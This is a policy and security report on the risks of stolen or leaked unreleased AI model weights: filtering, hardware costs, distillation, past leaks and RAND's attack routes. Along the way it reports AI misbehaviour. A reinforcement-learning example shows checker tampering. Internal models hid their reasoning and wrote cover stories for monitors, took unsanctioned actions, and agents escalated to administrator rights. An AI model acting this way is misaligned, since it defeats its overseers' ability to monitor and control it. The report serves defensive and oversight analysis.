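The filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from papers on the sensitive subjects. It flagged any document containing at least two of them, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. The strong version of the filter removed every flagged document throughout training. The weak version did the same in pretraining, but in the final phase, which used selected data, it ran flagged documents through a small classifier and kept those classified as harmless. This reduced the share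 removed in that phase from 9.36 to 4.96 per cent. Even when the team used the classifier in both phases, filtering added less than 1 per cent to the training compute.

To see what the models had learned, the team used WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to biological threats but harmless in itself. Models can answer many of these questions without knowing the subject. Simply choosing the longest option gives the right answer 46 per cent of the time. The team therefore also scored the models on 868 questions that are harder to guess from the options:

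| Training data | All questions | Questions that are hard to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 43.2% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 33.9% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 34.7% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 25% |

On the harder questions, filtering removed about half of the model's advantage over guessing. In another version of the test, where the models could not see the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. Average scores on general knowledge tests fell by less than one percentage point.

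For theft, it matters more whether the holder can put the missing knowledge back. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training the filtered models further on text about the missing subjects. The models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards the team added after pretraining. They note that this is still not much training in absolute terms, and that someone who can do a little of it can probably afford more. They suggest that good data may be harder to get. Creating the WMDP datasets and tests cost more than $200,000, and these are deliberately harmless stand-ins for dangerous material.

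Filtering also leaves gaps that more thorough filtering would not close. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone supplied it in the prompt. Another safeguard made this harder, but no combination of defences tested withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the information. Filtering also seems to work better on precise facts, which come from a small number of documents, than on tendencies such as producing toxic text, which a model can pick up almost anywhere. The experiments covered one subject and small models with no instruction training. It is not known whether a much larger model could work out the missing facts from what it does know.

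Filtering works from the first day of training, so it protects even a checkpoint from the first tenth of pretraining, though less than it protects the finished model. A thief who takes an early checkpoint has to supply the remaining training data and can use unfiltered text, which would teach the model much of what the lab left out, whereas someone who steals the finished model would have to add that material separately. Several frontier developers had mentioned filtering by 2025, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result, so outsiders have little basis for judging what any particular lab has done.

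The Chinese lab Moonshot removed cyberattack-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing the weights. In October 2026 it reported results from testing the model on tasks that involved exploiting real software flaws. The version trained with that material solved 90.5 per cent of the tasks and the released version solved 81 per cent, according to Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. The previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3 per cent.

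The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. One reason may be that finding and exploiting flaws depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot was trying to increase. Another may be that the cuts came late. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes the model as built on the same base as K3 and different mainly in its post-training. If so, anything K3 had learned about hacking in pretraining was still in that base. The result is therefore weak evidence about what filtering from the start could do for cybersecurity.

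For its comparison, Moonshot also needed a version without the cuts, which scored 90.5 per cent, higher than the version it released. Labs often train variants to measure the effect of a safeguard, and because these can be stolen too, an inventory of dangerous files needs to include them.

The table shows what a thief would find in each version, assuming the lab filtered its data from the start. It leaves out filters, bans and monitoring because no stolen copy has them.

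| Early version | Refusals and character training | Effect of data filtering | What the lab is likely to know about its dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint from pretraining | None | Present, but the holder chooses the data for the rest of training | Its loss and some quick ability tests |
| Base model | None, apart from habits picked up from the data | Present | Its general knowledge; dangerous abilities are hard to bring out |
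| Instruction-following checkpoint | Partial and sometimes misplaced | Present, except in variants trained on uncut data | Results of automatic tests |
| Helpful-only model | No refusals; other character training varies | Present | Its dangerous abilities, in some detail |
| Release candidate or finished model | Present, but removable | Present | The most, though still not everything |

### Whether removable safety training still matters

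Researchers have repeatedly shown that people with a finished model's weights can remove its refusals for far less than the model cost to train. A thief who steals the finished model can therefore soon have one as compliant as GPT-4-early and more capable, so some readers will object that the second column of the table hardly matters.

The objection is largely right about a skilled thief who wants to misuse the model. So a lab should not guard a release candidate less closely than a helpful-only model just because the release candidate refuses harmful requests. Losing the finished model can also be worse than losing an early version. A base model has no refusals, but the finished model can do much more, and a competent group will usually benefit more from the extra ability than from avoiding the work of removing refusals.

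The refusals still offer some protection against other thieves. Removing them takes hardware, skill and motivation, and many people who download a leaked model will run it as it is. This protection may not last, because one capable person can remove the refusals and share the altered model. Even so, the refusals might delay widespread misuse by days or weeks, which would help a lab or government trying to respond.

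A finished model has also been tested more. If it is stolen, the lab can tell the authorities which dangerous tasks the helpful-only version completed and which it failed. If a checkpoint from the middle of post-training is stolen, the lab may have to estimate those results from earlier and later versions.

The largest remaining difference is in how a model behaves when nobody has asked for anything harmful. Besides teaching a model to refuse harmful requests, safety training is also meant to make it report its work honestly, keep to the task and avoid causing damage along the way. A thief who wants a useful programming assistant has good reason to keep those habits, but an early version may not have them yet.

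### When the model itself misbehaves

A model can cause harm even when nobody intends to misuse it, by deceiving its user or taking reckless shortcuts on a harmless task. This endangers the thief as well as others. An agent with access to the thief's computers could delete files, report success when it has failed, or break into someone else's system because that seemed the quickest way to finish.

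Even ordinary reliability can come late in a model's development. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base model was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on TruthfulQA, a test of whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and that post-training then improved it greatly. However, OpenAI also found that the base model's confidence matched its accuracy well and that post-training made the match worse.

Reinforcement learning can also introduce new problems. Suppose four of the sixteen solutions in a group like DeepSeek's pass the automatic check, two of them by tampering with the checking program. All four get the same reward, so the training makes both tampering and honest solving more likely. When developers notice, they can repair the check and train the habit away, but a checkpoint saved before the repair still has it. The lab's records may describe the fault, but a thief who copies only the weights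 won't have them and may not know which of several hundred checkpoints is safe to use.

Labs do not yet have a reliable way to find all such faults, even in models they release. In September 2026, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low" in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, citing greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. Fortune (2026) reported that by then, models in internal testing at both Anthropic and OpenAI had taken unsanctioned actions in the real world. OpenAI had also slowed the release of its Astra model in August because it could not rule out critical cyber abilities. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signalled that the model was also showing signs of misalignment.

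*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reports that many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released. The article draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the debates inside the companies. They said that these models had been difficult, perhaps impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced had hidden their reasoning or written a "cover story" for the people and programs monitoring them. Some employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

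Neither company disputed that account in the replies Mills reports. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers its own use of models. The spokesperson added that Anthropic may slow down or hold back even when that has downsides, and that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security.

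The sources are anonymous and the article includes no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the models misbehaved or how hard the tests were. Worried people may also be more willing to talk to a reporter. But the article's general account is consistent with what the companies have published about their incidents and risk assessments, and the people it describes are among the few who have seen the models.

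If they are right, a thief would be stealing a model that its developers have struggled to control, even with monitoring tools and full records. That might deter a cautious government that knew about the problem. A criminal group would probably discover it by running the model, and the first people harmed might be strangers whose systems the model broke into. The article also describes a debate over whether to stop releasing future frontier models and keep them for internal use. That would keep the models from the public, but staff would still use them daily, so the weights would remain on the labs' disks, where they could be stolen.

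## Working out who could use a stolen early version

Someone who steals an early version also needs computers to run it, and how much computing power they have determines whether the model can work on one task at a time or on thousands. The risk added by the theft also depends on what they could already do with models that anyone can download or pay to use.

### The hardware for one copy

To answer at a useful speed, a server has to hold all of a model's weights in the memory of its accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic. A model with one trillion weights takes up one terabyte at one byte per weight. Nvidia lists 2.1 terabytes of accelerator memory for its DGX B300, an eight-accelerator server that is now shipping and draws about 14 kilowatts. The model therefore fits on one server, with about 1.1 terabytes left for the intermediate results of each conversation. Two bytes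 per weight would leave almost no room, so whoever had the model would probably round each weight to fit in one byte or less, which would reduce the model's quality somewhat.

Labs keep the sizes of their frontier models secret, and some may be several times larger. Five trillion weights at one byte each would need three of these servers, or a quarter of the memory in a 72-accelerator rack, which Nvidia lists at 20 terabytes. The next generation of servers makes little difference, since Nvidia's *DGX Rubin NVL8* lists 2.3 terabytes for eight accelerators. Wccftech's *NVIDIA DGX Station Upgraded With GB300 Blackwell Ultra Desktop Superchip* describes a desktop workstation with 748 gigabytes of memory. It could hold a trillion weights at half a byte each, but only about a third of the memory is on the accelerator, so the model would run slowly.

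The price of a B300 server depends on where the holder of the stolen model is. The Chinese business magazine Caijing reports in *倒卖B300* that one costs about $550,000 from the factory in the United States. American export controls ban its sale to China, but dealers in Shenzhen asked 5.5 to 7 million yuan in April 2026 and more than 17 million yuan (about $2.5 million) in October. Ferreira (2026) reports in *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* that the asking price had reached $3.4 million by late November.

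Renting is far cheaper for a short job. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* gives a median price of $5.45 an hour for the newest accelerators in November 2026, so eight would cost about $44 an hour, or $1,050 a day. The median includes chips cheaper than the B300, so eight B300s would probably cost more.

### Running thousands of copies, or finishing the training

One set of weights in memory can serve many conversations at once, so running "thousands of copies" means running thousands of agents in parallel. Nvidia cites an April 2026 benchmark in which DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, cost $0.24 per million tokens while each user received 102 tokens a second. An agent writing nonstop at that speed would cost about $2 a day, and 10,000 agents would cost about $21,000 a day. RAND's 2024 figure for GPT-4 was roughly twenty times as high per token.

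Few thieves would match that benchmark, which used highly tuned software, and a frontier model may need more arithmetic per token than R1. If each server could handle only 50 agents, running 10,000 would take 200 servers and 2.8 megawatts.

Finishing the pretraining takes much more computing power. By the 6ND rule (six operations per weight per token), training a trillion-weight model on 20 tokens per weight takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so a thief with a halfway checkpoint has 6 × 10^25 left to do. Nvidia rates the DGX B300 at 7.2 × 10^16 eight-bit operations a second. If training ran at a fifth of that speed, one server would need about 130 years and 1,000 servers about seven weeks. Many large models use only some of their weights for each token, which reduces the work in proportion, but labs often train on more than 20 tokens per weight, which increases it.

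| Task | Servers | Cost at the US factory price | Cost at the top Shenzhen price | Cost to rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run one copy | 1 | $550,000 | $3.4 million | $1,050 a day |
| Run 10,000 agents, 50 to a server | 200 | $110 million | $680 million | $210,000 a day |
| Finish the second half of pretraining | 1,000 | $550 million | $3.4 billion | $50 million in total |

These costs exclude staff, buildings and the fast network needed to train one model across 1,000 servers. A thief with little hardware would therefore want a model that already follows instructions, while an early checkpoint is useful mainly to a state or a large company. Post-training is a smaller obstacle, as DeepSeek's costs showed.

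Export controls hinder large operations more than small ones. Liu reports in *Nvidia's Powerful B300 Chips Spotted on Chinese State-Owned Network* that the Israeli security firm Lava found 32 B300 chips on a network linked to the state-owned China Telecom. Those chips would fill four servers, enough to run a stolen model but not thousands of agents at the rate assumed above. Caijing followed a middleman who spent two months looking for servers in Shenzhen without completing a sale. One seller would sell a single machine only if the buyer also ordered eight for later delivery.

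Renting AI chips abroad is also getting harder. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that Nvidia now expects its cloud partners to keep 51 per cent of their business non-Chinese. A new American rule on remote access was meant to limit these rentals too, but *US moves to 'close off indirect access' as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that one seller said the rule had set off a surge of B300 sales. A Shenzhen vendor in the same report also sells to Russians and Iranians, so even a heavily sanctioned state could probably find the hardware to run one copy of a stolen model.

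### What each holder could gain

States have the most uses for a stolen model. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) reports that Reuters reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found that military researchers had trained defence systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, which argues for sanctions, cites dozens of Chinese military contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models. There is clearly military demand for these models, but the examples also show how much a military can do without stealing any weights.

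The best evidence on misuse concerns cyberattacks. Anyone can download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which solved most of Moonshot's hacking tasks even after the company's cuts, so a stolen model would matter only if it were better at hacking. Some unreleased models probably are, judging by OpenAI's caution over Astra. While a lab holds such a model back, the lab can help defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have a comparable model, but a thief would be searching for the same flaws at the same time. An intelligence service with one important target might need only a few servers to run the model.

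A state or a rival company could also use the model for AI research. Anthropic uses its unreleased Model 2 for coding and data generation, which are much of the work any AI developer needs done. A rival would get less from selling access to the stolen model. In *Why Steal Model Weights?*, a short blog post on motives, Banerjee argues that a thief could not match the original lab's prices, because the lab has more hardware and economies of scale. If the stolen model had not yet been released, the lab could also release it and compete directly. Selling the model openly would also expose the theft, so a company would do better to use it privately.

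Criminal groups could use a stolen model for hacking and fraud, and a rented server would be enough to start. They could also threaten to publish the weights unless the lab paid, which would require no AI hardware. But the lab could never confirm that the group had deleted its copies, so it would have little reason to pay. A group might do better to sell the model to a government. Banerjee guesses that some states might pay more than $100 million, but doubts that the weights would be worth it if open-weight models were only a couple of months behind.

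An insider acting alone has the same options on a smaller scale. At $1,050 a day, a well-paid engineer could afford to run one copy for a few weeks, but would usually gain more by passing it on. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that in 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. Other insiders might publish the weights because they believe everyone should have them.

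A public leak gives the model to all these groups and to many people with no special skills. The greatest worry is that it could help these novices make biological weapons, since states with weapons programmes already have specialists. Companies added filters in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would meaningfully help novices, and a leaked copy would lack those filters. Failing to rule out such help is much weaker than demonstrating it, and a novice would still need materials and laboratory skill. Chemical weapons raise a similar concern, though the companies' published warnings have centred on biology.

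Any of these holders could also study the stolen version to find weaknesses in its released successor. On the lab's service, the lab can log repeated attempts to get around a model's refusals and ban the user. With the weights, a holder can make unlimited attempts in private and see how each input changes the model's internal calculations. Successive models often share a base, as Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro do, so some weaknesses are likely to carry over. After a theft, the lab can look for attacks that work on the stolen version, test them on the successor, and retrain it before release.

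### Cheaper ways to get similar abilities

People who doubt that theft matters much point out that a foreign developer can get many of a frontier model's abilities by paying to use it. In February 2026 Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Just Security, which recounts the disclosure, says companies doing this have faced no meaningful legal or commercial consequences. Breaking into a lab to copy its weights is riskier and plainly criminal.

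The American government made a broader accusation in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The agencies name six Chinese companies that they say collected billions of tokens from American models, "likely with Chinese government awareness". They call distillation the core of these companies' development and say it makes that work faster and cheaper. They also call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the value of data obtained this way.

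Some of the advisory's details are inconsistent. According to the advisory, DeepSeek distilled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. But R1 came out in early 2025, before the two American models were released in August and September. The agencies may have meant later updates of DeepSeek's models. Either way, the list of distilled models is poor evidence about how DeepSeek made the original R1.

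Chinese officials had already responded to the general charge at talks in Chengdu in July. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, says they defended distillation as a standard technique and were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments. After the advisory, a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as a deliberate attack on the country's AI development, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

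CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of 'systematic' distillation of U.S. AI models* reports that AI companies commonly distil other systems for legitimate work, and that American labs face lawsuits over their own training data. The US agencies accusing China accept that distillation can be legitimate, but object to the scale of the alleged distillation and the evasion of access rules.

The more important question for judging theft is how much ability distillation transfers. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said it was only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Reuters also reports that distillation can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips. Distillation also depends on continued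 access to the leading model. Axios reports that Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, has argued that the abilities of distilled models may not last as labs get better at detecting the practice.

Open-weight models also limit what a thief gains. RAND left openly released models out of its study because guarding one copy of a public file has no value. A stolen model similarly loses value as public models approach its capabilities. According to Just Security, Chinese models, many of them open-weight, have been about seven months behind American ones on average since 2023.

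By Ivanov's figures, open-weight models as a group gained about 14 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, so a stolen model with a seven-month lead over them would be about 8 points ahead. At that pace, the lead would disappear in seven months if the thief left the model unchanged. It would last about 14 months if the thief kept improving the model with public post-training methods and Ivanov's rate of 6.9 points a year from those methods held for a frontier model.

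### When there are no outputs to distil

These arguments are strongest for a model that customers can already use. An unreleased model has no public interface, so outsiders can't collect its answers and open-weight developers can't learn from them. The advisory's lists fit this, since outsiders could already query or download the American models on them. The lists don't prove that nobody has reached an unreleased model, because the agencies might not know about it or might not have disclosed it.

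Outside evaluators and trusted partners sometimes use a model before the public can, and an intruder with a tester's login could save its answers. Even a small set of answers can be useful. Researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 training examples in two languages for an Alibaba model, according to AsiaOne. A lab may also train its next public model on data from an internal one, as Anthropic could with Model 2's data. Customers and anyone distilling the public model would then get some of the internal model's abilities, but later and in weaker form.

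Theft or a leak is the main way for outsiders to get most of a model's abilities before its release, and they mainly gain time. If a lab held a model back for seven months, as OpenAI did with GPT-4, and open-weight models took another seven months to catch up, a thief could be using the model about 14 months before a free equivalent appeared. Distillation could shorten the wait for an equivalent, but only once the model was on sale.

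Stolen weights are also better for distillation than a public service. Labs often hide a model's full reasoning, ban suspicious accounts and limit how quickly customers can send requests. The three agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. None of these defences affects someone who has the weights. That person can also record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, not just the token it chose. The Cipher Brief's opinion article *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* warns that Chinese developers could distill a stolen internal model into smaller models that need less computing power. That would partly make up for their shortage of chips.

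### What the loss of a lead would change

The Cipher Brief's article argues that stealing internal models could strengthen China's military and cyber operations and help it reach lasting parity in AI. Its figures on what models can do date from early 2025, and models have since become much stronger, which makes guarding them more urgent. Just Security makes an economic argument about distillation that is at least as relevant to theft. Labs spend billions on computing because they expect customers to pay for abilities they can't get elsewhere. If rivals can take those abilities and give them away, labs have less to gain from the next investment.

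The strongest reason for doubt is the shortage of chips. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025, which estimated that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14 per cent. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their chips to it, the United States could run about five times as many copies. Stealing a model would save China the cost of training it, but China would still need chips to run it widely and to train its successor. The gap matters less for espionage or a few cyberattacks, which need far fewer copies than supplying a whole economy.

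AI research falls between these cases, and much of the disagreement depends on it. Banerjee considers an unreleased model worth stealing if it greatly speeds up research, and imagines one that makes a lab's AI research five times as fast. In six months, that lab would make as much progress as it otherwise would in two and a half years. A thief with fewer chips would gain less, because testing new ideas also takes chips. The gain could still be enough for a lagging country to catch up, and the resulting research would not become obsolete in a few months, as the stolen model would.

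A theft could also change how the original lab behaves. If the lab believed a rival was already using its model, it might release the model early to keep customers or cut short safety testing of the next one, and a government might press it to move faster. These reactions could do harm even if the thief made little use of the weights, and a mistaken report of a theft could cause them as easily as a real theft.

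Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use. If labs did this, foreign developers would have only weaker public models to distil, and open-weight models might take longer to catch up. A stolen internal model would then stay ahead of the alternatives for longer, so a state would have more reason to steal one. A lab that withholds a model for safety reasons should therefore expect to spend more on guarding it.

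## Finding the ways an early version can get out

In the two best-known leaks of a leading model's weights, the company had itself sent out the copy that leaked. Other incidents at AI companies have involved hackers or dishonest employees, but as far as the public knows, they obtained technical secrets or access to a running model, not frontier weights. Known incidents are a poor guide to the future, though, because a capable thief would try to leave no trace, and because labs now run AI agents on the same networks as their unreleased models.

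### Leaks and break-ins so far

On 24 February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of four base models with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. It sent the files to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent, a system in which downloaders share files with one another. The Verge reported that a researcher had compared the leaked files with Meta's official ones and found that they matched. The four models take up about 235 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, which fits on a cheap portable disk. Within about a week, a volunteer programmer had the smallest one running on a laptop.

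Nobody has publicly identified the uploader. Meta sent copyright notices to sites that hosted the files or tools for downloading them, but copies kept spreading. Meta continued to share the model with approved researchers, and in July 2023 it let almost anyone download the next version, Llama 2.

The French lab Mistral lost control of an early model in January 2024. An anonymous account uploaded a model with 70 billion weights, called "miqu", to Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. Users noticed that it answered much like Mistral Medium, which the company offered only as an online service. Within days Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early-access customer had leaked it. Mensch said it was an old model that Mistral had built on Llama 2 to start working with customers quickly.

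The leaked copy was quantised, with its weights rounded to take up less space, and it carried a watermark, or hidden identifying mark. If each customer's copy has a different watermark, a lab can tell whose copy leaked, although Mensch did not explain how Mistral had traced this one. Mensch suggested on the model's page that the uploader credit Mistral, rather than demanding that they remove it.

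RAND was referring to these two cases when it counted one leading model, arguably two, as having irreversibly leaked by 2024. Both companies had put copies on machines they didn't control. A lab can avoid this by letting partners use an early version over the internet while the weights stay on its own servers.

Two other well-known cases involved secrets about how to build models. In early 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and took details from a forum where employees discussed their newest technology. OpenAI told its staff and board but not the public. The New York Times revealed the intrusion in July 2024 and reported that the intruder had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models.

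In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Over roughly a year, Ding had uploaded to a personal account more than 2,000 pages of confidential material about the chips, networking and software that Google uses to train large models. The documents would help a rival build a training system, but they contained no finished model. Ding was allowed to read the material, so keeping strangers out would not have prevented the theft. A lab also has to watch what authorised staff copy and where they send it.

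Bloomberg reported in April 2026 that people had used Claude Mythos Preview without permission through an outside vendor's environment. Anthropic had offered the model only to selected organisations. The incident exposed the running model but not its weights.

The closest case to a confirmed theft of weights in 2026 happened at Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and fine-tunes models for customers. *警惕AI資安風險* (林, 2026) describes how Fireworks discovered on 6 October that someone was misusing its internal credentials. The company first said it had detected no unauthorised access to customers' models or datasets. On 24 October, intruders used the previous day's breach at its cloud provider to get into its development machines and run their own programs. Fireworks disclosed on 10 November that intruders had accessed some customers' datasets and incomplete model weights.

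Access does not prove that the intruders kept a copy, and an incomplete set of weights may not run. There is also no sign that the weights belonged to a frontier model. 林 links the incident to "LLMjacking", in which criminals resell access to language models that someone else is paying for, so the intruders may have wanted the computers more than the files. The case still shows how a supplier's supplier can expose a customer's unfinished model, and how an early assurance that models are safe can be out of date a month later.

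The *International AI Safety Report* found no publicly documented theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. The LLaMA and Mistral cases don't contradict this, because they were leaks of copies the companies had handed over. The lack of documented thefts is only weak evidence that none has happened, since a lab may not notice a theft and a state that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep it secret. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

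### RAND's list of routes

RAND tried to map the routes to a lab's weights without relying on past thefts of weights. Its team interviewed 32 experts: six government information security specialists, six prominent security industry figures, 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, four independent experts who had worked at such companies, and two insider threat specialists. It also looked for real attacks of each kind on any digital system. The team included a route if it found such an attack, if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public, or if most of the experts who commented thought the route was new but likely to work. It listed 38 routes, or "attack vectors", in nine categories. The last column of the table gives a typical defence.

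| Category | Routes | What it covers | A typical defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Exploiting software flaws, including "zero-days" that the software's maker doesn't know about | Fast updates, and as little software as possible on machines that hold weights |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Deceiving staff, cracking passwords, using exposed ones, widening the access gained | Physical login keys and narrow permissions |
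| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Flaws, back doors or stolen secrets in the system that decides who may read what | Strict control of master keys, and a second, independent check |
| Bypassing the main security system | 3 | Wrong settings, less secure copies, less secure ways to log in | An inventory of copies and repeated checks of settings |
| AI-specific routes | 5 | Flaws or planted code in machine-learning software, prompts that cause a system to run code, model extraction, distillation | Isolation of software that handles models, and limits on queries |
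| Non-trivial access to data or networks | 3 | Reaching disconnected networks, wiretapping, reading signals that equipment gives off | Encryption and shielding |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Everything from a planted device to an armed break-in or military takeover | Guards and tamper-resistant hardware, with government help in the extreme cases |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment, services, code or vendors | Vetting, and few suppliers with access |
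| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, planted job candidates, pressure through an organisation | Staff vetting, and approval by two people for sensitive actions |

The experts then rated each route's feasibility from 1 (low) to 5 (high) for each of the five attacker classes, which range from amateurs (OC1) to the top operations of leading states (OC5). They challenged draft scores and debated some of them in workshops. The published scores are a rough "center of mass" of their opinions, except that the team discarded claims that known attacks contradicted.

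Each score is for one operation by the most capable members of a class of attackers. The assumed target is an average technology company with only basic (SL1) protection, so a well-defended lab should do better than the scores imply.

A high score also doesn't mean that the attacker gets the weights. RAND counted an attack as a success if it brought the attacker closer to them, even if several more steps remained. The difference matters when a lab compares its copies. Suppose that reaching the main weight storage takes three steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of working once the previous one has worked. The whole path succeeds with probability 0.5³, or 12.5 per cent. Now suppose that an old copy sits on a server only one such step away. If the two paths are independent, the chance that the attacker gets at least one copy is

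1 − (1 − 0.125) × (1 − 0.5) = 0.56

Even perfect protection for the main storage would only lower this to 50 per cent. The numbers are invented, since RAND's scores are not percentages, but the example shows why a lab has to look for the easiest way to reach any copy.

RAND mainly concluded that defences have to be varied, because strong security against one category of attack does little against the others. Some tools are cheap, such as a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. Eight of the 38 routes were probably infeasible for amateurs, criminals and insiders but feasible for states, so stopping states takes extra measures.

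The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and the weaker attackers. They also agreed that insiders were a significant danger and that the AI-specific routes were hard to assess. They differed much more on physical access, supply chains and spies. They disagreed sharply about attacks that read stray signals from equipment, and about whether some attackers have zero-days available at scale. The evidence on these subjects is largely secret, so the scores are least reliable for the states that might most want an unreleased model.

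RAND said its scores might be too low because public cases are only a fraction of real ones, and capable states probably use some methods that outside experts have not thought of. The scores also assume a foreign state working in secret. A lab's weights would be much harder to protect if its own government were willing to use its power against the lab.

### Where an early version is exposed

During training, the weights are spread across the memory of thousands of chips, and the software writes checkpoints to large storage systems. Few people need to log in to such a cluster, so the greater worries are flaws in its software, malicious code planted in one of the many outside packages that training depends on, and physical access at a data centre that another company may own. Huge transfers between chips and storage are normal, so an extra one may not stand out. A lab can reduce the danger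 by allowing only approved software to run on the cluster and blocking its connections to the outside.

The research environment is where staff test checkpoints, compare them and train variants. OpenAI's *Securing research infrastructure for advanced AI* calls unreleased weights "paramount to protect" but adds that researchers must have enough access to do their work. These aims conflict whenever an experiment needs the weights themselves. Weights are most likely to get out of this environment through stolen credentials, wrong settings, extra copies or insiders. For work that doesn't need direct access to the weights, a lab can give researchers an interface that runs the model and returns results but doesn't let them copy the weights.

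Once a model is good enough for everyday work, many more employees and automated tools use it. They need only its answers, so it is easier to keep the weights away from them. The remaining routes include flaws in the servers that run the model, and prompts that trick the surrounding software into running an attacker's code. Someone with a stolen login could also collect outputs for distillation. Logging each user's requests helps against this kind of collection but doesn't protect against server flaws.

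Outside testers and partners bring in machines, employees and suppliers that the lab doesn't manage. Mistral's leak and the misuse of Mythos Preview both happened at this stage. Mistral's weights spread because a customer had them, while the outsiders who misused Mythos Preview could only use a running model. If a tester needs the weights, for example to study the model's internal calculations, the lab can have the tester work on its premises. OpenAI did something similar with sensitive records in the summer of 2026, when investigators from the evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research worked at its offices for six days.

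### Exposures peculiar to the months before release

RAND assumed that a frontier model has to be available online for customers, which limits how far a lab can isolate it. An unreleased model has no customers, so in principle a lab could isolate it much more than a released one, but developing a model exposes it in ways that selling it does not.

Training can produce many copies of an unfinished model. If a lab saved a checkpoint every six hours during a 90-day run, it would make 360 of them. For a model with a trillion weights at two bytes each, that is 720 terabytes, not counting the training records saved alongside them. A lab would normally delete most of these checkpoints, but researchers keep some for comparison, move others to a different cluster and start new variants from them, each of which produces its own checkpoints. A released service may also run on many servers, but these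 usually hold the same few files, and the lab knows what they are for.

A lab can easily lose track of copies of a model, even while searching for them. In July 2026, after an incident with its own AI agents, OpenAI began shutting down a family of internal models. According to its technical report on the incident, by 23 July the company had locked down the weights and believed all the family's workloads had stopped. On 29 July it found and shut down one more checkpoint, which had been getting little traffic. The search was part of an emergency response involving teams from across the company, so an overlooked checkpoint could probably go unnoticed for much longer in ordinary times.

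OpenAI then moved the checkpoints into restricted storage, removed the copies from their original research locations and began changing the encryption keys. Fortune (2026) quotes the company as saying it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted" the main model from research access. Only a small number of staff had used that model before the incident, but there was evidently more than one copy and more than one place to look.

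Access also tends to accumulate. Researchers move between projects, and a permission granted for one urgent test may still work months later. Programs can accumulate access too. Many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for installing software packages, and agents later used it to gain administrator rights over the service that supplied the packages. A credential that expires after each run and works for only one task gives an intruder much less access.

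A lab can find these routes by starting with the files instead of the network plan, which shows where copies are supposed to be and so is least helpful for finding forgotten ones. It can search every storage system, including backups and machines run by suppliers, for files that match its weights. It can then list the people and programs able to read each file, and trace where the machines holding them could send data.

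### AI agents inside the lab

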